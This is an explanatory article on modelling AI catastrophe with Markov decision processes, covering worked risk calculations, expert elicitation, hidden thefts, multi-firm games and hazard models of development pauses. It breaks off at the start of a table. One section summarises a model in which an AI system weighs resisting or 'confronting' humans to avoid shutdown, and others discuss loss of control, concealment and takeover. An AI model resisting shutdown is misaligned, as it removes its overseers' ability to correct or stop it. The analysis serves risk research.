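# Markov decision processes for AI catastrophe scenarios and the problem of setting their transition probabilities

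## How a Markov decision process represents an AI catastrophe

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a situation that changes step by step, partly by chance and partly through someone's choices. It consists of states, actions and the probabilities of moving to each possible next state, given the current state and action. People use it to find the best action in each state. MDPs came out of operations research in the 1950s. Ecologists, economists and health researchers now use them, and they are the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error.

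An MDP can also describe how AI development might go badly wrong. While development is proceeding normally, an outside party might steal the weights (learned parameters) of a leading model, or AI systems might start to act outside the control of the people responsible for them. Either event might end in a catastrophe, or people might recover from it, or the danger might pass for good. Each of these situations can be a state in the MDP. The moves between states have probabilities, which developers and governments can change by their actions. Once every probability is set, simple algebra gives the chance that the process ends in catastrophe.

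Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide AI risk modelling into two parts. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation assigns likelihoods and severities to those steps. They think each is of little use alone, because scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs and estimates without scenarios are incomplete. An MDP combines both and also represents decisions. Its states and possible transitions are the scenarios, and its probabilities are the estimates.

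### The parts of the model

MIT's *Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of course notes on machine learning, introduces the parts of a Markov decision process with the example of an unreliable old machine. You put an object in and choose one of three *actions* by pressing a button: wash, paint or eject. The object's four possible *states* are dirty, clean, painted and ejected. If you press "paint" on a clean object, it comes out painted with probability 0.8, stays clean with probability 0.1 because the paint misses, and becomes dirty with probability 0.1 because it gets covered in rusty dust. These three numbers are *transition probabilities*, usually written P(s′ | s, a), the probability of being in state s′ one time step after taking action a in state s. For any one state and action, they add up to 1 because the object must end up in one of the states, possibly the one it started in.

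Once the object has left the machine, no button can bring it back, so "ejected" is an *absorbing state*, one that the process never leaves. In a model of AI risk, catastrophe is the obvious absorbing state. There may also be a good absorbing state, in which the danger has permanently ended.

A *reward* is a number attached to what happens in a step, and it encodes what the decision-maker cares about. The machine's owner gets +10 for ejecting a painted object and pays 3 for most other button presses. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. If somebody fixes the policy, there are no choices left, only chances, and the MDP turns into a *Markov chain*, the same model with the actions fixed. (Computer scientists who verify systems with these models often use the word "scheduler" for a policy, as *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability (Extended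 Version)* (2025) does.)

In reinforcement learning, the decision-maker is normally the AI system. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets up its MDP for AI catastrophe this way. The AI acts, the rewards represent its designer's preferences, and an extra set of transition probabilities describes what happens if nobody deploys the AI. If the question is which precautions to take, it makes more sense to treat a developer or a government as the decision-maker. The AI systems' behaviour then becomes part of the transition probabilities, along with thieves, rival companies and luck. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the rule that anything the decision-maker cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. By that rule, setting a security budget is one of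 the developer's actions, while the transition probabilities cover whether a thief gets in anyway.

The *Markov property* is the assumption that gives the model its name. The probabilities of the next state depend on the current state and the current action, and on nothing earlier:

Pr(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ, Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, …, S₀, A₀) = Pr(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ)

Here Sₜ is the state at step t and Aₜ is the action taken there. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* recommends reading the Markov property as a restriction on the state, which has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If a theft three years ago still matters today, today's state has to include the fact that it happened. Whether an MDP of AI risk satisfies the Markov property therefore depends mostly on how carefully somebody chose the states.

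### The Bellman equation

To compare policies, one needs the *value* of each state: the total reward that a decision-maker can expect from there onwards. Adding up the rewards along every possible future is hopeless, since there are infinitely many futures. The Bellman equation gets around this by looking only one step ahead. For a policy π,

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words: the value of a state is the reward from this step, plus the average value of the states that might come next, each weighted by its probability. The factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. There is one such equation for each state, and each equation is linear in the unknown values, so a model with five states needs five simple equations at most.

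That version evaluates a policy somebody has already chosen. To find the best one, replace the fixed action by the best available action:

V(s) = maximum over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

For catastrophe risk the rewards can be very plain. Give −1 for entering the catastrophe state and 0 for everything else, and do not discount, so that γ is 1. The value of a state is then minus the probability that the process ever reaches catastrophe from there. One can drop the minus sign and work with the probability directly. Write h(s) for the chance of ending in catastrophe from state s. Then h is 1 in the catastrophe state itself, 0 in a lastingly safe one, and everywhere else it is the average of h over the possible next states:

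h(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · h(s′)

The discount can be left out here by setting γ to 1. MIT points out that the total reward over an unlimited future can then grow to infinity, but in this case it stays finite because a process can enter an absorbing catastrophe only once. Discounting would make a catastrophe in thirty years count for less than one next year, so the result would no longer be the probability of a catastrophe.

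The plain reward scheme treats all worlds without a catastrophe as equally good, so it doesn't penalize delays or forgone benefits in themselves. Anyone who cares about those has to include them in the rewards.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in the following example are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Each time step is a quarter of a year. There are five states and, for now, no choices, so this is a Markov chain.

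| From ↓ / to → | Normal | Weights stolen | Loss of control | Safe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94% | 3% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Weights stolen | 0% | 92% | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| Loss of control | 30% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| Safe | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Catastrophe | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Each row is a current state, and its entries are the probabilities of being in each state next quarter. "Safe" means the danger is permanently over. Safe and Catastrophe are absorbing, so each has 100% on the diagonal.

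Even a table this small contains many assumptions. The process cannot move directly from Normal to Catastrophe, so something else has to go wrong first, and the chance of catastrophe in the first quarter is zero. After a theft, the process cannot return directly to Normal, because a thief cannot un-copy the weights, but it can return through Loss of control. If a thief takes the weights and people then lose and regain control of an AI system, the process returns to Normal, which does not record that the thief still has the copy. This is probably wrong as a description of the world, because the theft can still affect what happens next, while the Markov property lets the transition probabilities depend only on the current state. Adding a state for "normal, with a stolen copy in circulation" would fix this.

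The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses "loss of control" only for a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The state with that name in the table is much milder, because control returns with a probability of 30% each quarter and three in four exits from the state lead back to Normal. An analyst who entered an expert's probability for the Report's scenario into this table would be confusing two different events.

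Now for the chance of ending in Catastrophe. Write N, W and L for that chance when starting from Normal, Weights stolen and Loss of control. Reading across the rows, with 1 for Catastrophe and 0 for Safe:

N = 0.94 N + 0.03 W + 0.01 L

W = 0.92 W + 0.03 L + 0.01

L = 0.60 L + 0.30 N + 0.10

The 2% and 4% chances of reaching Safe have vanished because they multiply a zero. (That zero has to come from the analyst. The equation for Safe on its own would be "x = x", which any number satisfies.)

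Collect each unknown on the left:

0.06 N = 0.03 W + 0.01 L

0.08 W = 0.03 L + 0.01

0.40 L = 0.30 N + 0.10

Then divide each line by the number in front of its unknown:

N = 0.5 W + 0.1667 L

W = 0.375 L + 0.125

L = 0.75 N + 0.25

Dividing removes the quarters in which the process stays in Normal and gives the probability of each move out of it. When the process leaves Normal, it goes to Weights stolen half the time, to Loss of control one time in six, and to Safe one time in three.

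Next, substitute the second line into the first:

N = 0.5 × (0.375 L + 0.125) + 0.1667 L = 0.3542 L + 0.0625

and put the result into the third:

L = 0.75 × (0.3542 L + 0.0625) + 0.25 = 0.2656 L + 0.2969

So 0.7344 L = 0.2969, which gives L = 0.404. Substituting this value for L gives W = 0.375 × 0.404 + 0.125 = 0.277 and N = 0.3542 × 0.404 + 0.0625 = 0.206.

The chance of ending in Catastrophe is therefore about 20.6% from Normal, 27.7% from Weights stolen and 40.4% from Loss of control.

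A theft raises the risk by only seven percentage points here, for two reasons. The 20.6% risk already includes the chance of a theft, since half of all departures from Normal are thefts. The table also gives a world with stolen weights twice the chance of becoming Safe in any quarter (4% against 2%). One could defend that assumption if a theft shocked governments into action, but one could also find it absurd. The chance of becoming Safe affects the answer as much as the probabilities of bad events do, and a reader who checked only those probabilities would miss it.

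Multiplying the expected time in each state by the chance of moving from it straight to Catastrophe gives the same figure and shows where the risk comes from. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, explains how to compute the expected number of steps that a chain spends in each non-absorbing state before it ends. Starting from Normal, the example spends on average 22.7 quarters in Normal, 8.5 in Weights stolen and 1.2 in Loss of control. Each quarter in Weights stolen carries a 1% chance of moving straight to Catastrophe, which contributes 8.5 percentage points. Each quarter in Loss of control carries a 10% chance, which contributes 12.1, for a total of 20.6. Well over half of the risk therefore passes through Loss of control, where the process spends less than a twentieth of its time.

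### Why the long-run figure is not the ten-year risk

The 20.6% is the chance that the process ends in Catastrophe, however long that takes. People who ask about AI risk usually have some period in mind, and over ten years, which is forty steps, the chance is lower. *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (2016) calls the first quantity an "unbounded" reachability probability and the second a "step-bounded" one.

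To get the step-bounded kind, start with zero steps left, when the chance of a future catastrophe is 0 from everywhere except Catastrophe itself, and apply the one-step equation over and over. With one quarter left, the risk is 0% from Normal, 1% from Weights stolen and 10% from Loss of control. With two quarters left, the risk from Normal is 0.03 × 1% + 0.01 × 10%, or 0.13%. These are the two shortest roads to disaster: a theft followed at once by a catastrophe, or a loss of control followed at once by one. Carrying on in the same way gives, from Normal:

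| Period | Chance of catastrophe within it |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.6% |
| 5 years | 7.2% |
| 10 years | 13.7% |
| 20 years | 18.9% |
| No limit | 20.6% |

After ten years, the process has reached Catastrophe with probability 13.7% and Safe with probability 57.6%, leaving a 28.7% probability that it has reached neither. Roughly a quarter of those unfinished histories later reach Catastrophe, which accounts for the seven-point gap between the ten-year and eventual probabilities of catastrophe. The process takes an average of 32.4 quarters, a little over eight years, to reach one of the two states.

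The risk is also uneven over time. The first year contributes 0.6 percentage points, while an average year in the first decade contributes about 1.4, because the process has to enter a troubled state before it can reach catastrophe. Multiplying the first year's figure by ten would therefore give less than half of the ten-year risk.

The long-run figure depends heavily on including the Safe state. According to LibreTexts, if a chain can reach an absorbing state from every state, it ends up in one with probability 1. Removing Safe from the table and moving its probability to "stay" leaves Catastrophe as the only absorbing state, so the long-run risk becomes 100% whatever the other numbers are, provided they are not zero. The 20.6% estimate therefore rests on the assumption that a lasting end to the danger is possible and comes fast enough to matter. For a sceptic who thinks the danger can never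 end for good, only the figures with a time limit are informative, and those would also be higher without Safe.

The ten-year figure also has a weakness, because it excludes catastrophes after year ten. A precaution that only delayed every catastrophe past that point would appear to eliminate the risk. The right figure depends on the decision, and a risk estimate is nearly useless unless it states the period it covers.

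### Adding a choice

The example so far involves no decisions. To add one, we let the developer in Normal choose between carrying on as before and a second action, "strengthen security", which halves the chance of theft from 3% to 1.5% per quarter. This action may also delay the Safe outcome, for instance by taking people and money from the work that would end the danger. Under this action, the chance per quarter of reaching Safe is d, which is 2% if there is no delay and less if there is. The chance of loss of control is still 1%, and the remaining probability is the chance of staying in Normal.

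The equation for Normal now contains a choice, and since the aim is to keep risk low, the better action is the one with the smaller result:

N = the smaller of

- 0.94 N + 0.03 W + 0.01 L (carry on)
- (0.975 − d) N + 0.015 W + 0.01 L (strengthen security)

The other two equations do not change. The example is now a full MDP, and the equation for Normal is the Bellman equation for the best policy. That equation is no longer linear, because it contains "the smaller of", but with only two actions in a single state, we can solve the linear equations once for each action and compare the results.

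*The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) cites the classical result that, for the long-run probability, some policy that depends only on the current state and never randomises does as well as any other. A developer therefore cannot improve on this by strengthening security only in alternate quarters or by tossing a coin. With a deadline, the best action can also depend on the time left. If only two quarters remain, strengthening security is better, because it lowers the chance of theft and the delay in reaching Safe has no time to cause harm. Over decades the delay matters, because every additional quarter in Normal is another in which somebody may steal the weights or lose control. How large a delay would cancel the benefit depends on the numbers in the table.

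### Where the numbers would come from

According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, solving the Bellman equation outright depends on three assumptions that rarely hold in practice: the decision-maker knows the transition probabilities accurately, the computer is fast enough, and the states have the Markov property. For a game like backgammon, with about 10²⁰ states, the obstacle is computing speed. A pocket calculator can solve a five-state model of AI catastrophe, but the obstacle there is that nobody knows the transition probabilities.

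A robot can learn transition probabilities by repeating actions many times and counting the outcomes, but nobody can rerun the development of AI a thousand times to count how many thefts end in disaster. Touzet and colleagues describe the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic, meaning that it comes from incomplete knowledge, and name the lack of historical data as one cause. Marklund and colleagues include this kind of ignorance in their definitions by treating the transition probabilities themselves as random quantities. The spread of those quantities represents what the designer does not know, but someone still has to specify it.

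Transition probabilities can be set through *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities, and the uncertainty about them, from people with relevant knowledge. Medicine and food safety have used it for years. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends it where empirical evidence is unsuitable or does not exist. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* acknowledges that critics doubt the method's validity, but defends it as one of the only options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence. This modest defence applies to AI about as well as it does to environmental health.

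Structured elicitation follows a set procedure instead of informally asking experts for a number. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* sets out what any version must include. Someone must define the question precisely, choose experts with the right expertise, decide how they will express their judgement, go through the evidence with them, and question them in a way that counters known psychological biases, especially over-confidence. For the example above, experts would have to supply eight probabilities, and three more for the second action. These judgements would be linked, because someone who thinks that AI companies are careless in general will probably give high numbers for both theft and loss of control. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*, a guide for public health modellers, asks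 analysts to represent such dependencies explicitly in the model.

People who discuss the results often describe them as "calibrated", and the word has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

In forecasting, probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often events happen, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10 percent chance occurs. Anyone can check this by waiting to see what happens. The "calibrated expert judgment" that Touzet and colleagues call for would be worth having only if it were calibrated in this sense.

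In economics and many other kinds of modelling, calibrating a model means adjusting its inputs until it reproduces a target number. The resulting inputs are more clearly called *fitted parameters*. If somebody is convinced that the long-run risk of catastrophe from Normal is 10%, they could make the example agree by cutting the chance of moving from Loss of control to Catastrophe from 10% to about 0.2% a quarter, with the difference added to the chance of staying in Loss of control. They could instead leave that number alone and raise the chance of moving from Normal to Safe from 2% to about 6.7% a quarter. Both versions produce exactly 10%, but neither adds any support for that figure. The best precautions would also differ between them, because losing control is nearly harmless in the first version, while safety arrives three times as fast in the second.

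The confusion is harmful when the target is itself somebody's opinion. An analyst might fit the transition probabilities to a well-known researcher's overall probability of catastrophe, say 10%, and truthfully report a "calibrated" model whose output is 10%. A reader who knows the word from forecasting will think the model has a good track record, when its output only reproduces the researcher's estimate.

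## Choosing the states, and the published models that come closest

A modeler has to define the states before anyone can estimate the transition probabilities between them. In the five-state example, redefining the states changes the long-run risk by several percentage points, even if every expert gives the same answers as before.

### How finely to divide the story

A state is a group of situations that the analyst treats as interchangeable. This does no harm if they all have the same probabilities of moving to each next state, but loss of control probably doesn't meet that condition. In the example, the process has a 30% chance each quarter of returning from loss of control to Normal and a 10% chance of moving to Catastrophe. Suppose those are averages over two equally common kinds of episode (the numbers are again invented). Each quarter, mild episodes have a 50% chance of recovery and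 a 4% chance of catastrophe, while severe ones have a 10% chance of recovery and a 16% chance of catastrophe.

The averages are exact in the first quarter. But mild episodes end sooner, so 87% of the episodes still running after a year are severe. The remaining episodes have an average chance of about 15% of recovering in the next quarter, while the single-state model still uses 30%. Over a whole episode, the chance of catastrophe before recovery is 25% with a single state and averages 34.5% with two. Starting from Normal, the eventual risk is 20.6% with a single state and 24.0% with two.

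A state needs to be split when the situations it covers lead to different futures or call for different actions. But every split adds a row of probabilities to estimate, and experts have even less evidence about a narrowly described event than about a broad one.

The boundary of the worst state needs the same care. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for US regulation. It has a footnote on where to draw the line for an irreversible AI takeover. A takeover would probably involve many steps, with the AI gaining a little power at each. An early line, such as the moment when a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data centre, is somewhat vague, and people may not agree on it. A late line, such as a billion deaths, is clear, but by then governments may long since have lost the power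 to intervene. An MDP can use both lines, with a separate state for the period between them. Hardly any action helps in that state, and a single takeover state would hide that.

Modellers also disagree about what belongs in the catastrophe state. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, assume for their model that a superintelligent AI with a decisive advantage over humanity is not in itself a catastrophe, because it still has to use the advantage to cause one. The economist Li Gan, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), counts an irreversible loss of human control as the catastrophe and includes no later stage. An expert could consistently think that such a loss of control is several times as likely as a catastrophe in Barrett and Baum's sense.

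### Memory, and what it costs

Splitting states also lets an MDP account for past events. In the five-state example, a theft no longer affects the probabilities once people have lost and regained control of an AI system. Adding a state for "normal, with a stolen copy in circulation" doesn't fix this by itself, because Loss of control has only one row of transition probabilities, which applies however the process got there. Loss of control has to be split into two states, one for when a theft has occurred and one for when it hasn't, with recovery from the first leading back to Weights stolen. With all other numbers unchanged, the eventual risk rises from 20.6% to 22.2% from Normal, and from 27.7% to 30.4% from Weights stolen.

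Time since a theft works in the same way. Stolen weights may be most dangerous while the model is still near the frontier, and much less dangerous two years later. The analyst can replace the state "weights stolen" with "stolen within the last year" and "stolen earlier". If the first state has to last exactly a year, the analyst splits it into four one-quarter states in a row, which health economists call tunnel states. The capability of the best AI systems probably matters more than either, since a theft or a loss of control has different consequences at each level. Distinguishing three levels of capability triples the number of non-absorbing states.

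The number of probabilities grows faster than the number of states. Each row must add up to 1, so a row with n possible next states needs n − 1 probabilities, and every state that is not absorbing needs one row for each action. If any state could follow any other, the totals would be:

| What the states record | States | Probabilities, one action | Probabilities, three actions |
|---|---|---|---|
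| The five-state example | 5 | 12 | 36 |
| Also whether a theft preceded a loss of control | 6 | 20 | 60 |
| Also three levels of capability | 14 | 156 | 468 |
| Also whether a theft is recent or old | 20 | 342 | 1,026 |

Asking experts for a thousand probabilities is impractical, but most of them can be set to zero, as in the original example, which needed 8 numbers instead of 12. The 14-state model needs 38 probabilities for one action and 114 for three if only one thing can change per quarter and the example's other restrictions still apply. An analyst can cut the number further by assuming, for instance, that the chance of a theft depends only on the security budget and the level of capability. With each such assumption, the analyst decides something instead of asking an expert, who may know more about it.

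### Leaving time out

The simplest way to reduce the number of states is to leave time out of the model. A *fault tree* starts from a bad outcome and works backwards through the conditions that would produce it, combined with AND and OR. An *event tree* starts from a first event and branches forwards through what might follow. Engineers have long used fault trees to assess the safety of nuclear power plants, and Barrett and Baum applied them to superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects.

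Their tree has catastrophe at the top and, two layers down, six conditions that must all hold:

- superintelligence through an AI's repeated improvement of itself is possible
- somebody builds an AI that can start the process
- containment fails
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting on them

Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on the conditions because they considered many of them too uncertain to quantify without much more research. Doing so would take six numbers, each the probability of a condition given that the earlier ones hold. Their product, the probability that all six conditions hold, is sensitive to small changes. Raising each number from 80% to 90% roughly doubles it, from 26% to 53%. The numbers need to be conditional because a project that is careless about containment is probably also careless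 about goals, in which case multiplying six separately judged probabilities would make the risk look too low.

A tree of this kind cannot represent an AI that escapes, is back under control within a month and escapes again a year later. It also doesn't distinguish a catastrophe next year from one in thirty years. Barrett and Baum include actions as decision nodes, which they borrow from influence diagrams, a related kind of drawing. Their five options include confining the AI and setting up review boards for risky research. But each option is decided on only once, so the tree cannot represent a policy such as "strengthen security now, and stop development if there is a theft anyway", which needs a sequence of states. For a question that doesn't involve such a sequence, such as whether review boards are worth having, the tree is arguably the better tool because people can check its six numbers.

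### Thefts that nobody notices

An ordinary MDP assumes that the decision-maker always knows the current state. This assumption fits theft poorly, since a competent thief tries to leave no trace, and it is also unreliable for loss of control if an AI system is concealing what it does. A *partially observable* MDP (POMDP) drops the assumption. The decision-maker sees only a signal, such as an alarm, whose probability depends on the true state, and keeps a *belief*, a probability for each state. Marklund and colleagues define catastrophic performance for ordinary MDPs first and extend the definitions to POMDPs in an appendix.

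After action a and signal o, the new belief b′ follows from the old belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) is proportional to O(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

where O(o | s′) is the probability of the signal in state s′ and the sum runs over all states s.

Suppose there is a 3% chance of theft each quarter and no other events occur. The company's alarm catches half of all thefts as they happen, never catches one later and never goes off by mistake. Over five years, the chance of no theft is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. The chance of a first theft that nobody notices is half of the remaining 46%, or 23%. If the alarm has stayed silent throughout, the probability that a thief already has the weights is therefore 23 / (54 + 23), about 30%, whereas an ordinary MDP would place the developer in the Normal state with certainty.

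Hidden states also change which actions are worth taking. A developer with a 30% belief in a past theft might pay for a forensic investigation even when nothing seems wrong. In an ordinary MDP an investigation is worthless, since it can only reveal what the decision-maker already knows. Adding hidden states means eliciting more numbers: how often each kind of hidden event sets off an alarm, and how often alarms are false. It also makes the model much harder to solve. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) cites the classical result that planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means that no known method solves large cases in reasonable time. Models with five or six states are still manageable.

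### When other players react

An MDP has one decision-maker, and the transition probabilities represent everyone else's behaviour. This works as long as the others would behave the same way whatever policy the decision-maker adopted. But their behaviour often depends on the policy, and the AI system's behaviour may too.

Saklakov builds a small MDP in which the AI system decides. It earns a reward r at each step. Also at each step, humans may shut it down with probability p, and then it earns nothing ever again. Alternatively it can "confront" them: it pays a one-off cost C and enters an absorbing state in which nobody can shut it down. With discount factor γ, the values of the two policies are

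comply: r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

confront at once: γr / (1 − γ) − C

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, complying is worth about 50 steps' reward and confronting is worth 99 minus the cost of confrontation. Confronting is therefore better unless its cost exceeds about 49 steps' reward. With γ below about 0.91, the system would comply even if confrontation had no cost, because it discounts future reward too heavily for avoiding shutdown to be worthwhile. Saklakov represents an aligned AI by setting the cost so high that confronting is never better.

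He also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, then with the same values an attempt would be worth making only if its chance of success were above 51%, even if the attempt itself carried no penalty.

Raising p, the probability per step that humans shut the system down, gives a misaligned system a stronger reason to resist. If p is 5% instead of 1%, complying is worth only 17 steps' reward, and the system does better by confronting humans as long as this loses it less than 82 steps' reward. A developer's MDP that fixed the chance of loss of control at 1% would omit this effect and count readier shutdown as pure gain. The model gives conditions under which an idealised system would resist, but no probability that a real one will, and real AI systems may not maximise a discounted reward in this way.

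A *stochastic game* extends an MDP to several decision-makers. The probabilities of the next state depend on every player's action, written P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) for two players, and each player has their own rewards. Two players with three actions each have nine combinations of actions, so the 14-state model, with its 38 probabilities per action, would need 342. Worse, there is no longer a single best policy to compute. The usual solution is an *equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, and a game can have more than one.

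Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two AI firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which could stand for the progress of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than a firm's full speed. The state consists of the two firms' capabilities and the threshold. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits arrives at a hazard rate that depends on how far above it the firm is. A firm's own capability raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers them at rate β.

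If both firms slow to the speed of the threshold, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). Fudenberg and Koh construct their cautious strategies for the case where the danger of racing, expressed as an equivalent constant hazard, is at least that large. They find that when the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. The reverse holds when the hazard is high, and in between both are equilibria.

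Transition probabilities are hard to elicit in the middle region because the same inputs allow both safety and disaster. Two firms that start at the threshold and stay there never run any risk, while two that race forever are certain to end in disaster. An analyst who knew every input perfectly still could not tell whether the eventual probability of disaster is 0 or 1. An expert who gives a number is in effect guessing which equilibrium the firms will settle into.

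Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if a firm's newest capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, because a cheat can build a larger lead before the rival responds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models secrecy between countries. Two governments have agreed to pause, but either could secretly restart, and monitoring turns up evidence at random times. With the example's payoffs, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, even though most attempts would still succeed. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats after two years needs only 5.7 months to catch up with the leader, compared with 12 months at the start. Cooperation stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months.

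The visible capability gap between the two countries does not change during that pause. An analyst who used the gap as the state would treat the first month and the twenty-fourth as the same situation, and the Markov property would fail.

### A formula in place of the table

Hazard models, of which Gan has published several versions in late 2026, get around the hundreds of probabilities with a formula. Capability F runs continuously from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The hazard rate of catastrophe at time t is

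λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The first term in the brackets is the danger of having a model of that capability in the world, and it accumulates for as long as the model exists. The second is the danger of moving to a stronger model, so it depends on how far capability advances and adds nothing during a pause. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. Summing the hazard over the whole period gives a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

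Written as an MDP, the model has a state made up of capability, safety knowledge and computing power. The actions are the shares of computing power that go to customers, capability research and safety research. The catastrophe is the only random event. The model leaves out theft and any loss of control from which people recover. The decision-maker is a regulator who has to commit to a rule before knowing how productive safety research is. A world that survives until F reaches 1 is safe from then on, which corresponds to the Safe state in the five-state example.

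Gan takes several of the formula's numbers from a worked example on the AI Futures Project's page. There, the climb from F = 0 to F = 1 takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Under a "safety-case regime", in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to around 40%. The AI Futures Project gives these figures "for the sake of example", attributes them to hypothetical assessors and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed and the difficulty of alignment. Gan acknowledges this and describes the results as showing what the example's judgements imply.

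Some other inputs are assumptions, such as that computing power doubles every six months and that three quarters of the danger falls in the upper half of the capability range, which at full speed means the last three months. The remaining inputs are fitted parameters. The most important of these, the productivity of safety research, is fitted as follows.

A 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, because 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75, and a 40% probability corresponds to 0.511. Gan models the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual rate and computing power stays constant. The pause itself adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, so to reach a total of 0.511, a year of research has to reduce the original 1.386 to 0.493, a factor of 0.356. Compounded over twelve months, this means each month of research reduces all later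 hazard by 8.3%.

So the 8.3% is just the monthly figure that turns one illustrative probability into another, assuming, debatably, that a regulatory regime can be treated as a pause. It contains no information about safety research. If the AI Futures Project had written 60% in its example instead of 40%, the same steps would have given 3.6% a month, and the model would have reproduced the 60% just as exactly.

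A difference of that size can overturn the paper's main result. Gan asks whether a regulator can guarantee both a hazard ceiling of about 1.6% a month per company and a 12-month limit on any delay. At the fitted productivity, a lab that devoted everything to safety research would need 17.2 months to bring the final model under the ceiling, and it has 30. Refitting the parameter to 60% with the same ceiling raises the time needed to 31.5 months, so no rule could meet both guarantees.

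Some results depend less on the targets. Other forecasts are far below 75%, and Gan quotes surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. Rerunning the scenario at 25%, 10% and 5% does not change the conditions for keeping both promises, because the ceiling is scaled along with the hazard. The model's probabilities of catastrophe do change, because they start from the input figure.

A fit can also fail, which is more informative than success. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, makes three competing labs the decision-makers and fits one more parameter, how strongly a commercial prize depends on arriving early, so that the labs choose to put half of their computing power into capability research. No value of that parameter works if the climb takes less than about 13 months or if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%. The medians of the researcher surveys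 are below that risk threshold, so someone who accepts them has to give up something else in the racing model, such as the assumption that the labs stop at half. A successful fit shows only that the assumptions can all be true together, and it adds no support for the 75%.

### What a pause does in these models

In the baseline of Gan's single-frontier model, a 12-month pause at the very start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The first AI model is not very dangerous, so waiting adds little risk, and what is learned during the year makes all the later models safer.

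That last clause is an assumption. Gan's baseline favours starting the pause on the first day, although it uses numbers from the AI Futures Project, which cares most about slowing down late, when AI systems are smart enough to help with alignment. The first day remains the best start if stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless as capability rises, the best start moves to month 9, and the pause leaves a risk of 27%.

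A pause can help even when safety research achieves nothing. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the lab then passes through the dangerous levels faster. For a one-year pause at the start, this lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the lab is then running a dangerous model while it waits. The benefit also requires the danger of advancing to grow no faster than the speed of advance. If the danger grows faster, the rapid progress after the pause could cancel the benefit.

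With two countries, the result depends mainly on which state the model treats as absorbing. In Gan's version, an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe with a probability of 80%. A 24-month joint pause reduces this to 7% if the first country to reach F = 1 ends the danger for both, for example by intervening against the other's systems. If each country's AI remains dangerous until that country reaches F = 1 itself, the probability is still 79% with the same pause. Nearly all of the pause's benefit therefore depends on the choice of absorbing state, which Gan calls a substantive assumption rather than a result.

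Some rules also have opposite effects in the single-frontier and two-country versions. A cap on monthly hazard lowers the leader's own risk from 75% to 65%. But when a rival is racing under the same first-to-finish rule, the cap raises global risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in development and the rival catches up when both are most dangerous. Gan also tested the rules in the single-frontier model under ten different assumptions about safety technology. Pausing with extra safety research lowered the risk in all ten, by 21 to 68 percentage points, while the effect of the hazard cap ranged from a 24-point increase in risk to a 74-point decrease.

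The direction of some effects therefore stays the same when the assumptions change, but their size rarely does. An analyst could reasonably conclude from these models that an early pause used for safety research looks better than a single country slowing down late, but the models give much weaker support for the 15% figure.

### Where the numbers came from

| Model | Structure | Decision-maker | Source of the numbers |
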